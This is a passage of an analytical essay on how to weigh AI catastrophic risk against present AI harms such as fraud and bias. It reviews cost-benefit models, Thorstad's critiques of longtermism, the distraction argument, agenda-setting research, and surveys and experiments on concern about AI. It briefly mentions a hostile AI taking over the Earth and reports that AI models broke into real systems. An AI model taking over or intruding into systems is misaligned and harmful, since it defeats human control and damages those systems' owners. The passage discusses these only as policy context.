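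The Stanford economist Charles Jones focuses on AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins by noting that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies:

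*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years, measured in years of consumption. With inputs that Jones considers low (an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180), optimal safety spending is about 1.8% of GDP.

The full model allows for diminishing returns. In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best level of spending falls to zero if the risk is one-tenth as large or the spending is one-fifth as effective. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, such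 as an extinction risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

The 8.1% is an average of the best policies from many runs, each of which assumes that the true inputs are known. That average is not necessarily the best policy for a government that doesn't know them. Jones also assumes that more spending always lowers the risk, which rules out spending that backfires. The money in the model comes out of consumption, so the result supports spending more on AI safety in total, but not taking the money from fraud prevention.

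### Thorstad's objections

Both studies count mainly benefits to people alive now. But many philosophers who put extinction first do so because they think preventing it would also save an enormous number of future lives. This view is a form of longtermism, and Thorstad argues that its supporters have greatly overestimated the benefit.

The central claim of *High risk, low reward* is that the more dangerous someone thinks the world is, the less they should expect to gain for the distant future by making this century safer. Thorstad uses a simple model from Ord, in which each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, compared with nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

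Suppose a program lowers this century's risk by a tenth, say from 20% to 18%. In the model, that is worth a tenth of the value of one century, whatever the original risk. A higher risk means the program is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but it also means the people it saves will probably not survive much longer.

The benefit becomes astronomical only if humanity is in a short "time of perils" and will soon be very safe. If the 20% risk lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, the same program is worth 16 centuries. If the danger lasts 20 centuries, the program is worth less than half a century. Thorstad compares humanity to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person has good reason to spend heavily on survival. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time left.

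Thorstad doubts that humanity will be safe soon. Settling other planets, for instance, would protect humanity from an asteroid, but a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a hostile AI that had taken over the Earth.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) challenges a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had argued that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, assuming humanity could survive for another billion years. But to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep existential risk below about two in a million in every century. Thorstad objects that people today have little control over risks so far in the future.

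Thorstad also objects that these calculations ignore other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie studied a $250 billion program that would cut the risk of human extinction from biological threats by 1% in every century. In one of their models, the program cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000. If the program lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000.

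The third mistake concerns population. MacAskill imagined 50 quadrillion future people, but if birth rates settle at the low levels many demographers expect, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

Whether a program still looks worthwhile after these corrections depends on who is paying. Governments often value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so some might still fund biosecurity at the lower end of Thorstad's range. A charity that can work anywhere in the world has cheaper ways to save lives. Thorstad cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets saves one person from malaria, so $100 million would save 20,000. To save that many of the world's 8 billion people on average with the same money, an AI program would have to cut the probability of extinction by 2.5 in a million, more than a hundred times the break-even point for the US government.

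One reply to Thorstad is that AI may not be a danger that recurs every century. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that superintelligence will arrive only once, and that a benign superintelligence might then control the other risks. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote but leaves it aside. *How bad would human extinction be?*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, points out that Ord's model also can't represent anything that requires units of time shorter than a century, such as forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

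The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues more generally, in a reply Thorstad quotes in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, that even a 1% chance that the time of perils hypothesis is true would make the expected benefit huge, so Thorstad needs to do more than call the evidence inconclusive. Thorstad answers that 1% is far too high, because the hypothesis requires the risk to be very high now, to fall at least ten-thousandfold within a few centuries, and then to stay low for perhaps a million years. Yetter-Chappell's reasoning is valid, but Thorstad is right that the 1% figure needs an argument to support it.

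### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog takes Chappell's reasoning much further in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He grants that Thorstad's corrections might make preventing extinction a hundred times less valuable, but argues that this makes no practical difference. If there is a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10^52 happy people, the expected number is 10^48. Cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 would then add 10^28 expected lives, or 10^26 after dividing by a hundred.

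On this reasoning, no program for people alive today could compete. A funder would have to turn down a guaranteed end to all fraud, or a cure for malaria, for a 1 in 100 quintillion chance of saving the future. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and Pascal's mugging is the best-known example. Thorstad points out that a critic could just as easily imagine a future dictator who tortures everyone for a very long time, which would count against saving humanity. Chappell finds such futures much less credible than the time of perils. To settle this disagreement, both sides would have to compare how likely the scenarios are, and multiplying by 10^52 doesn't help them do that.

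The infinite losses that Richards and colleagues warned about make expected values even harder to compare. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that global ruin really is an infinite loss because it lasts forever, and that cost-benefit analysis is therefore no longer useful. But a fraud program might also reduce extinction risk very slightly, perhaps by helping people trust official warnings. Its value would then be infinite too, and the rule could not rank the two programs.

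One option is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad lists proposed thresholds ranging from one in 100,000 down to 5 in 10 quadrillion. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the chance of reducing AI risk is not that small. They point out that people sensibly wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, when the risk of dying is about one in a million, and they estimate a probability ten times that for $1 billion of AI spending. The $100 million program could break even with a far smaller effect, small enough to be ignored under some of the proposed thresholds. But a threshold makes more sense for society's whole effort than for each grant, because it would be odd to count a large program but ignore the same program split into small grants.

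The case for spending something on catastrophic risk does not depend on these vast numbers. The $100 million example counts only the current US population. Jones's main results give future generations no weight, and Shulman and Thornley calculate that $517 billion of their $646 billion benefit would go to Americans alive today. Thorstad accepts that his arguments do little to weaken the case for programs that are justified by their benefits to people alive today.

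Shulman and Thornley also think governments should not justify spending on safety by its effects on the distant future. A government that gave overwhelming weight to the loss of future generations would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of the same safety, because they would fund the most effective measures.

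### Giving extra weight to certainty or to poorer people

At the official value of a life, saving seven people is worth $100 million. A road barrier at that price might be almost certain to save seven people. The AI program at its break-even point also saves seven people on average, but it has a 2.1-in-100-million chance of saving everyone and will almost certainly save nobody. Standard cost-benefit analysis treats the two as equally valuable.

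A funder who wants to be confident of achieving something might rank the programs differently. One way to model a mild preference for certainty is to raise the probability of success to a power slightly above one, which shrinks small probabilities more than large ones. With a power of 1.2, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction counts as about 6 in 100 million. The AI program's benefit then falls from $47 per dollar to about $3, just below the fraud program's $3.54.

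But caution can also favor the AI program. People buy fire insurance knowing they will probably never use it, because they especially want to avoid the worst outcome. A government that reasoned this way would give extra weight to extinction. Counting it as three times as bad would raise the AI program's benefit to about $141 per dollar. Insurance seems the better comparison for a government, whose job is to protect people rather than to be sure its own grants made a difference.

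Analysts can weight losses for inequality because losing $1,000 hurts a poor person more than a rich one. A simple weight is the average income divided by the victim's income. If fraud victims earn half the average, their losses count double and the fraud program yields $7.08 per dollar. An AI program with a 10% chance of working yields less than that, but one that is sure to work yields more. If the victims earn twice the average, the fraud program yields $1.77.

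Fraud may therefore be a poor example of a present harm that deserves extra weight. The FBI reports that investment scams were the costliest type of crime in 2025, at $8.6 billion. People need savings to lose money that way. The weights would add more to the estimated value of a program against software that underpays low-wage workers. On the catastrophic-risk side, the official value of a life already includes such a weight, because the Department of Transportation uses the same $14.2 million for everyone, even though poorer people can afford to pay less for safety.

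## The distraction argument and theories of limited attention

Many critics say that talk of AI catastrophe displaces work on present harms, a claim known as the distraction argument. If they are right, work on catastrophic risk has a downside that no budget shows. Comparing a fraud program with an AI program by expected value leaves this out, because the comparison assumes that funding one does not affect the other.

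### The main versions of the argument

According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the June 2023 *Nature* editorial against talk of AI doomsday complained that such talk encourages countries to race each other, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The editorial also complained that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, reply that it is absurd to think people can't worry about two things at once.

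A person can care about both present harms and catastrophic risk, but a parliament has a limited number of sitting days. Richards and colleagues base their version of the distraction argument on limited money and attention, which they also cite when discussing asteroids. People take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so they tend to focus on the same issues. Making extinction a global priority therefore takes effort away from something else. Ryan Calo, who wrote the 2016 *Nature* article with Crawford, makes the same point in an essay that The Wire Science republished.

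Richards and colleagues also worry that laws written with extinction in mind will work badly for other problems. A ban on releasing models openly might help keep a dangerous AI under control, but it could also make AI systems less transparent and protect monopolies. This conflict between remedies would remain even if lawmakers had unlimited time.

Other critics are more concerned with how talk of extinction affects the people who hear it. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes a contrast effect, in which privacy and misinformation seem minor next to human extinction. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* (May 2023), Whittaker compares the warnings to children's ghost stories, which frighten everyone until they find the stories hard to disbelieve. She thinks this fear distracts people from the fact that a handful of corporations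 control the technology.

Some object to the word "existential" itself. Geoffrey Hinton said on CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own, and Whittaker was stunned that anyone would deny that present harms are existential for the people who suffer them. Joy Buolamwini, known for research on bias in facial recognition, also criticizes the focus on extinction, and in *Unmasking AI* (2023) discusses lethal weapons, the deaths of individuals and structural violence together. Swoboda and colleagues find this discussion unclear, though it makes sense if the point is that a death counts just as much when humanity survives.

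A person can accept the distraction argument without thinking extinction unlikely. In a November 2026 interview for *Wharton's Mollick* (Mills, 2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said that of course people should worry about the apocalypse, but that it was "stealing all the attention" from a thousand other problems. One of these is how to encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them.

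Richards and colleagues go further and claim that the distraction runs only one way, so prioritizing present harms would not impair work on extinction. Limited attention can't explain this asymmetry, because an hour spent on bias is also an hour not spent on extinction. They also need the premise that solving present problems makes extinction less likely. They offer examples of this, such as tools against AI scams that would also help people resist a manipulative superintelligence.

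### Which steps lack support

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: hype and investment increase, executives dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation, companies steer public debate toward the future, and politicians write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

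Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that extinction warnings caused the increase. They think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the warnings. More investment could also pay for work on both present harms and catastrophic risks.

AI executives are prominent in policy discussions, but executives from powerful industries usually are. Tobacco and energy companies gained influence while playing down the risks of their products. Swoboda and colleagues accept that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but attribute the lobbying to the profit motive.

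They find little evidence that companies consistently steer debate toward future risks. In early 2024 Google took Gemini's image generator offline because its pictures were biased and historically inaccurate, which suggests that companies worry about present harms when those harms threaten their brands. Whistleblowers also accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to spread alarm would have had little reason to suppress such warnings.

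California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also cite Grunewald's data, in which interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as extinction risk became more prominent. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer who cleans training data to remove bias may be doing nothing to prevent loss of control.

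Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but the paper's reasoning can be judged on its merits. The reasoning is strong against the claim that companies use talk of extinction to change the subject. It is weaker against Richards and colleagues, who do not rely on any of the four effects and need only assume that lawmakers and journalists have limited capacity and that extinction uses some of it. Swoboda and colleagues answer that one issue can gain attention without another losing it. But most of their evidence shows that present harms still receive attention, and those harms might have received more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

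### Level, share and what would otherwise have happened

Suppose a legislature holds 100 hearings a year. Last year five were about AI, all on present harms. This year, after a public debate about catastrophic risk, 12 are about AI, with eight on present harms and four on catastrophe. The absolute level of attention to present harms has risen from five hearings to eight, but their share of AI hearings has fallen from 100% to 67%.

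One side can cite the level and the other the share, but neither number shows whether crowding out occurred. That depends on how many hearings on present harms the legislature would have held this year without the debate about catastrophe. Since the legislature always holds 100 hearings, the four on catastrophe must have replaced four others. The table shows which hearings they could have replaced.

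| Hearings on present harms without the debate | Effect of the debate on present harms | Effect on hearings unrelated to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +3 | −7 |
| 8 | 0 | −4 |
| 10 | −2 | −2 |
| 12 | −4 | 0 |

The two effects always add up to −4. If lawmakers would have held 12 hearings on present harms anyway, the distraction argument is entirely right. If they would have held only five, the debate led to three extra hearings on present harms, and people who care about housing or farming have more reason to complain.

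Before-and-after totals can refute the claim that lawmakers abandoned present harms, but they can't rule out crowding out, because ChatGPT could have made lawmakers more interested in every AI issue. Both kinds of hearing would then increase, even if one was limiting the growth of the other. A falling share is even weaker evidence, because the share falls to 67% in every row of the table. The share also depends on which total is used. As a share of all 100 hearings, present harms rose from 5% to 8%.

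Estimating the missing number requires a comparison. If a similar legislature had no debate about catastrophe and its hearings on present harms rose from five to ten, we could infer that the first legislature would have held two more hearings without the debate. This inference holds only if hearings would otherwise have followed the same trend in both legislatures. A country that argues a lot about extinction may also have more AI companies and more AI news, so good comparisons are hard to find.

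Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to groups at random. If researchers show headlines about extinction to only half the participants, the other half's answers indicate how worried people would have been without them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran such an experiment and found that these headlines did not reduce concern about immediate harms. But survey participants don't have to divide limited hearing time among issues, as legislators do, so we can't infer from this result what happens in a legislature.

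A memo could prove that a committee chair canceled a hearing on hiring software to make room for one on extinction. That would be one case of displacement, but it wouldn't show the net effect, because the debate over extinction may also have prompted another committee to look into fraud. Similarly, spending records show how much a donor gave to prevent extinction, but not whether the money would otherwise have gone to present AI harms. The donor might have given it to malaria research or kept it.

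### How issues compete for attention

Theories of agenda-setting, which explain how some issues and not others come to occupy the media, the public and lawmakers, give some idea of what would have happened without the attention to catastrophic risk. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, argue that public attention is scarce because the media and other public arenas each have a limited "carrying capacity", and that problems compete for places and need continuing drama to keep them. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, gives the example of a network television newscast, which had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories.

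This theory supports the distraction argument in two ways. Extinction is more dramatic than a biased risk score, which helps it attract attention. Attention in one arena also helps an issue gain attention in others, so a story that leads the news is more likely to reach a legislature. But the theory does not specify which issue loses attention as a result. A story about extinction could replace one about deepfakes or one unrelated to AI, such as a train crash.

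Zhu tried to measure such losses with a model of how news moves public concern:

change in *P* = *b* × Σ(*M* × *Qᵢ*) − *c* × Σ(*Nᵢ* × *P*)

Here *P* is the percentage of the public who name the main issue as the country's most important problem, and *M* is the amount of news about it. *Qᵢ* is the percentage who name a rival issue *i*, and *Nᵢ* is the amount of news about that rival. The variables on the right side are from the previous week, and *b* and *c* measure how strongly news affects people. The first sum represents people who switch from rival issues to the main issue because of news about it, and the second represents people who switch away from the main issue because of news about its rivals.

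Zhu applied the model to the US budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991, using 16 national polls, the front page of the *New York Times* and three evening newscasts. War news shifted public concern away from the deficit, and deficit news shifted it back about as strongly. But news about either issue made people more concerned about the recession, probably because reporters kept mentioning the economic consequences.

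Zhu considers zero-sum competition the norm because four of the six relationships fit it. This is a generous reading, since only two of those four were statistically significant and the remaining two of the six were significant in the opposite direction. Asking people for the most important problem also builds competition into the measure, because someone who switches their answer from the deficit to the war may be just as worried about the deficit as before. Zhu answers that people allowed to name as many problems as they like still name only four or five on average.

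Peng and Zhu's *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (2022), a later study of the American public agenda from 1958 to 2020, supports Zhu's general view. Competition prevailed over cooperation and coexistence, according to *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), a summary from CCR, the research center that Zhu directs. Still, present and catastrophic AI risks may be more like the war and the recession than the war and the deficit, because a reporter who writes about superintelligence will often mention jobs. Zhu also cites a study of news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, in which coverage of one disease either had no effect on coverage of the others or increased it.

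The timing of public attention matters as well as its quantity. In 1972 Anthony Downs divided public attention to a problem into five stages. Few people notice the problem at first. The public then becomes alarmed and enthusiastic about solving it, people realize how much progress would cost, interest declines, and the problem drops out of view. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that government organizations are most active during the peak of public concern or just after it. If extinction dominates a brief peak of interest in AI, governments could miss the chance to create an agency for present harms, even if the public returns to those harms later.

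The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a "policy window" opens when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and a favorable political mood come together, and that it usually closes soon. Advocates keep proposals ready and attach them to whatever problem has caught lawmakers' attention. Under this theory, extinction warnings might open a window for a deepfake bill drafted years ago, or they might help a frontier-risk bill take the only slot on the legislative calendar. The theory also suggests that having a finished proposal can matter more than having the most frightening problem.

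Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, also political scientists, argue in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that governments respond to problems out of proportion to their severity. Governments neglect warning signs for years and then overreact, so most budgets change little from year to year while a few change enormously. If this is right, ten extinction warnings might draw no attention away from present harms before an eleventh draws away a great deal, and researchers measuring average effects could easily miss this. Jones and Baumgartner also point out that a government's leaders can handle only a few issues at a time, while its committees and agencies handle many in parallel. The distraction argument is therefore more plausible for a president's time or a vote of the whole legislature than for hearings in separate committees.

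### The finite pool of worry

Worry may work differently from attention. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber developed the idea in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment fluctuates, and researchers later used it to explain why concern about climate change fell after the 2008 recession. The COVID-19 pandemic tested the hypothesis much more severely, because a new threat suddenly occupied almost everyone.

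*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people considered climate change as serious as before. The fourth measure asked how serious it was for themselves and their families, and the average fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world, against 33% for COVID-19.

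Attention to climate change does seem to have fallen. The share of tweets from Britain that contained the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% to 0.064%. The share could have fallen simply because people tweeted more about other things, but the total number of tweets would have had to more than double for the number of climate tweets to stay level, which seems unlikely. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that sharing of climate links on Facebook in the United States fell by 80% in spring 2020, recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires, and then fell again.

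Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, compared attention and worry directly in the United States, Italy and China. As COVID-19 took up more attention, climate change received less, but worry about climate change did not fall. People who worried more about one threat tended to worry more about the other. However, the review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites evidence from other studies that worry about climate change declined during the pandemic and armed conflicts, and calls the findings mixed.

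For AI, this evidence counts more against the contrast effect that BMJ describes than against the argument from limited time. If a pandemic barely made climate change seem less serious, a one-sentence statement about extinction is unlikely to make people stop caring about fraud. But the pandemic did make people talk less about climate change, and a legislature can neglect a problem that voters still worry about.

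The pandemic's effect on concern about climate change is an imperfect guide to whether extinction warnings distract people from AI bias. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a permanent part of people's pool of worry after decades of publicity. Concern about AI bias is newer and may be easier to displace. But extinction warnings have never disrupted daily life as the pandemic did, so they may be less likely to displace other concerns.

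### Other ways the two concerns could interact

One alternative is that the two concerns reinforce each other, as in the first row of the table. Warnings of extinction may draw people to the subject of AI, and they may then learn about deepfakes. The remedies may also overlap. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing current problems could help prevent extinction. Price and Connelly suggest a less direct link, in which addictive algorithms could worsen a mental health crisis and so leave society less able to cope with any other threat. These are reasons to expect reinforcement, but demonstrating it would require evidence that present harms would have received less attention without the debate about extinction.

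Both AI concerns could also grow at the expense of unrelated issues, just as popular stories about police incompetence would probably lead editors to want more stories about police corruption and fewer about real estate. However, many newspapers assign reporters to particular subjects, and a technology reporter who spends the week on extinction has less time for biased software. Issues within the same story can also compete for attention. In *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, Jang and Park studied four months of news, blogs and tweets after the 2014 *Sewol* ferry disaster in South Korea, and found that media attention to the government and to another target of blame displaced each other.

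Some people who worry about extinction suspect that the quarrel is really about status. They point out that the distraction argument, taken literally, would also apply to health care and climate change, which compete for headlines too. Yet hardly anyone tells campaigners for one to be quiet for the sake of the other. People do complain that a war on drug cartels distracts from treating addiction, but those two sides are political opponents on many other questions. On this view, if the public accepts that AI could cause extinction, it will trust the people who warned of it on everything else too, and trust their critics less. Critics who think those people care little about bias would then expect work on bias to suffer, even with plenty of time and money.

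Whittaker's interview with Fast Company gives this explanation some support. She complained that Hinton had not stood by Gebru and others when they took risks to challenge the companies. She also said that people found it easy to ignore women, particularly women of color, and then believed a warning because it came from "the father". The dispute is partly about who deserves to be heard, which has practical consequences because lawmakers get many of their proposals from the experts they invite.

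But status can't be the whole explanation, because many critics believe the extinction claims are false. If a movement claimed that demons had possessed the police, a campaigner against police corruption would call it a distraction and wouldn't want to be embarrassed along with it when the claim proved false. The status explanation also doesn't fit Mollick well, since he takes the risk of an apocalypse seriously and still wants more discussion of jobs.

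## Experiments and surveys on public and expert concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people rate AI's present harms as less serious. Their three online experiments with 10,800 people found no consistent drop in these ratings, although one experiment came close to showing one.

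### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential risk. A second read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. They also preregistered their hypotheses, so they could not change them to fit the results.

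In Study 1, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how likely AI was to cause certain harms or be capable of causing them, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. The researchers then worried that this question mixed up a harm's probability with its severity. In May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, in June, 4,800 Americans answered all three questions.

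Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 points in Study 3. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Study | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
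| Capability | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upward because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses, a few of which would probably have fallen below 0.05 by luck. Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the one in Study 1 is clearly more than chance variation.

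The fall in rated impact in Study 2 is awkward because it is what the contrast effect predicts. Its P value misses the usual significance cutoff by only 0.001, which is a poor reason to ignore it. Study 3 is a better reason. It had more participants and found a small rise, and its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way. A fall of 0.42 points is well outside that range. However, Study 3 had no British participants, while half of those in Study 2 were British. The data are public, so another researcher could check whether the fall came from the British half.

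Both kinds of concern rose in Study 1, which is also evidence against the idea that people have a finite pool of worry. But the headlines changed opinion about extinction by only about a quarter of a point, which is too small a change to have displaced much of the other concern.

In Study 3, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, even after reading about existential risk. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is surprising if one could end humanity. Participants could not indicate on a ten-point scale that one outcome was thousands of times worse than another.

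### What ratings leave out

Reading five headlines is far less exposure than people get from years of news. The pause letter and the extinction statement were also widely reported in 2023, so some participants in the control group had probably heard the warnings already. All participants were recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. The researchers balanced the samples for ideology and gender, but they did not test legislators, editors or foundation staff, whose choices matter most to the distraction argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI as human, likewise accepts the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but considers the questions about funding and regulatory attention open.

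A more basic problem is that participants can raise their rating of one risk without lowering their rating of another. Suppose a participant rates fraud at 7 and extinction at 4, then reads the headlines and rates fraud at 7 and extinction at 8. The participant is as concerned about fraud as before, but if they have time to write to a legislator about only one issue, they will now probably write about extinction.

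Hoes and Gilardi did collect some answers that come closer to a choice between kinds of harm. They asked participants to rank outcomes by impact and, in Study 2, by likelihood. They also asked about support for AI policies and invited people to sign a petition for responsible AI development. Their article lists these measures but gives results only for the ratings. The rankings would be the most useful, because one issue can move up only if another moves down. The petition would be less useful, since a person worried about either kind of harm could sign it.

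In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), other researchers showed participants pairs of proposed AI regulations and made them pick one from each pair. The proposals differed in their objective, in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and in whether the rules would be national or international. A researcher could adapt this method by showing half the participants extinction headlines and then making everyone choose between a deepfake law and a frontier-risk law. Nobody appears to have published that experiment, or an independent replication of Hoes and Gilardi's.

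### Do only 3% of researchers worry about extinction?

Some surveys make people choose by asking for their greatest worry. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* takes its headline from one such survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In June and July 2024, the University College London team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. About 8% started the survey, and the final data cover 4,260 people.

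The 3% figure comes from the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" People answered in their own words, and the researchers sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. The headline is wrong because a person who named misinformation may also worry about extinction.

The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Several other harms that critics want to put first ranked about as low as extinction (3.4%), including bias (4.5%), privacy (4.0%) and concentrated power (3.9%), and fraud was lower still at 0.9%. If extinction's low figure were a reason to give it little attention, there would be a stronger reason to give fraud little attention.

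The categories also split up concern about catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together with existential risk, these categories cover between 4% and 12% of answers, depending on how much they overlap. The malicious use category could also include the fear that a terrorist will design a pathogen. The answers are from mid-2024, two years before Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems, so opinion may have changed.

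About half the researchers in the survey thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. (The survey left the term undefined, but it usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) Of those who thought so, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. They were also more likely to name privacy (5% compared with 2%) and much less likely to name hype (2% compared with 10%). This is only a correlation, but it doesn't suggest that fear of future AI crowds out concern for privacy.

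O'Donovan and colleagues also gave researchers a list of possible negative effects of AI, taken from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Researchers and the public chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service.

### Why a low rank can go with strong support

Suppose every voter in a town thinks fraud is the most serious AI problem and extinction is the second. If pollsters asked for their top worry, 0% would name extinction, even though they all might support spending money to prevent it.

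Real surveys suggest a similar gap. Only 3.4% of the answers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey named existential risk, but Intelligibberish reports that 78% of the 111 experts surveyed by Severin Field thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

People may also rank extinction low because they think it is unlikely, while still thinking it likely enough to be worth preventing. In 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%. A researcher who gives that estimate could sensibly name misinformation, which is already happening, as the greatest worry. But a 5% risk would still justify a large budget if spending could reduce it.

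O'Donovan and colleagues object that this kind of question treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that the group behind the survey focuses on existential risk. The first objection is fair, since being an expert in building AI doesn't make someone an expert in forecasting. The answers also depend heavily on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard whose organizers asked the audience nearly the same question beforehand. The average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers.

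High agreement can be misleading too. An expert can agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, bias and privacy without having to choose among them. The 78% figure doesn't show that those experts would take money from fraud prevention to pay for AI safety, and the 3% figure doesn't show that researchers would oppose paying for it.

### The MIT Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts to rate present harms and catastrophic risks on the same scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. The 24 risks ranged from discrimination and fraud to AI that pursues its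 own goals, and experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise.

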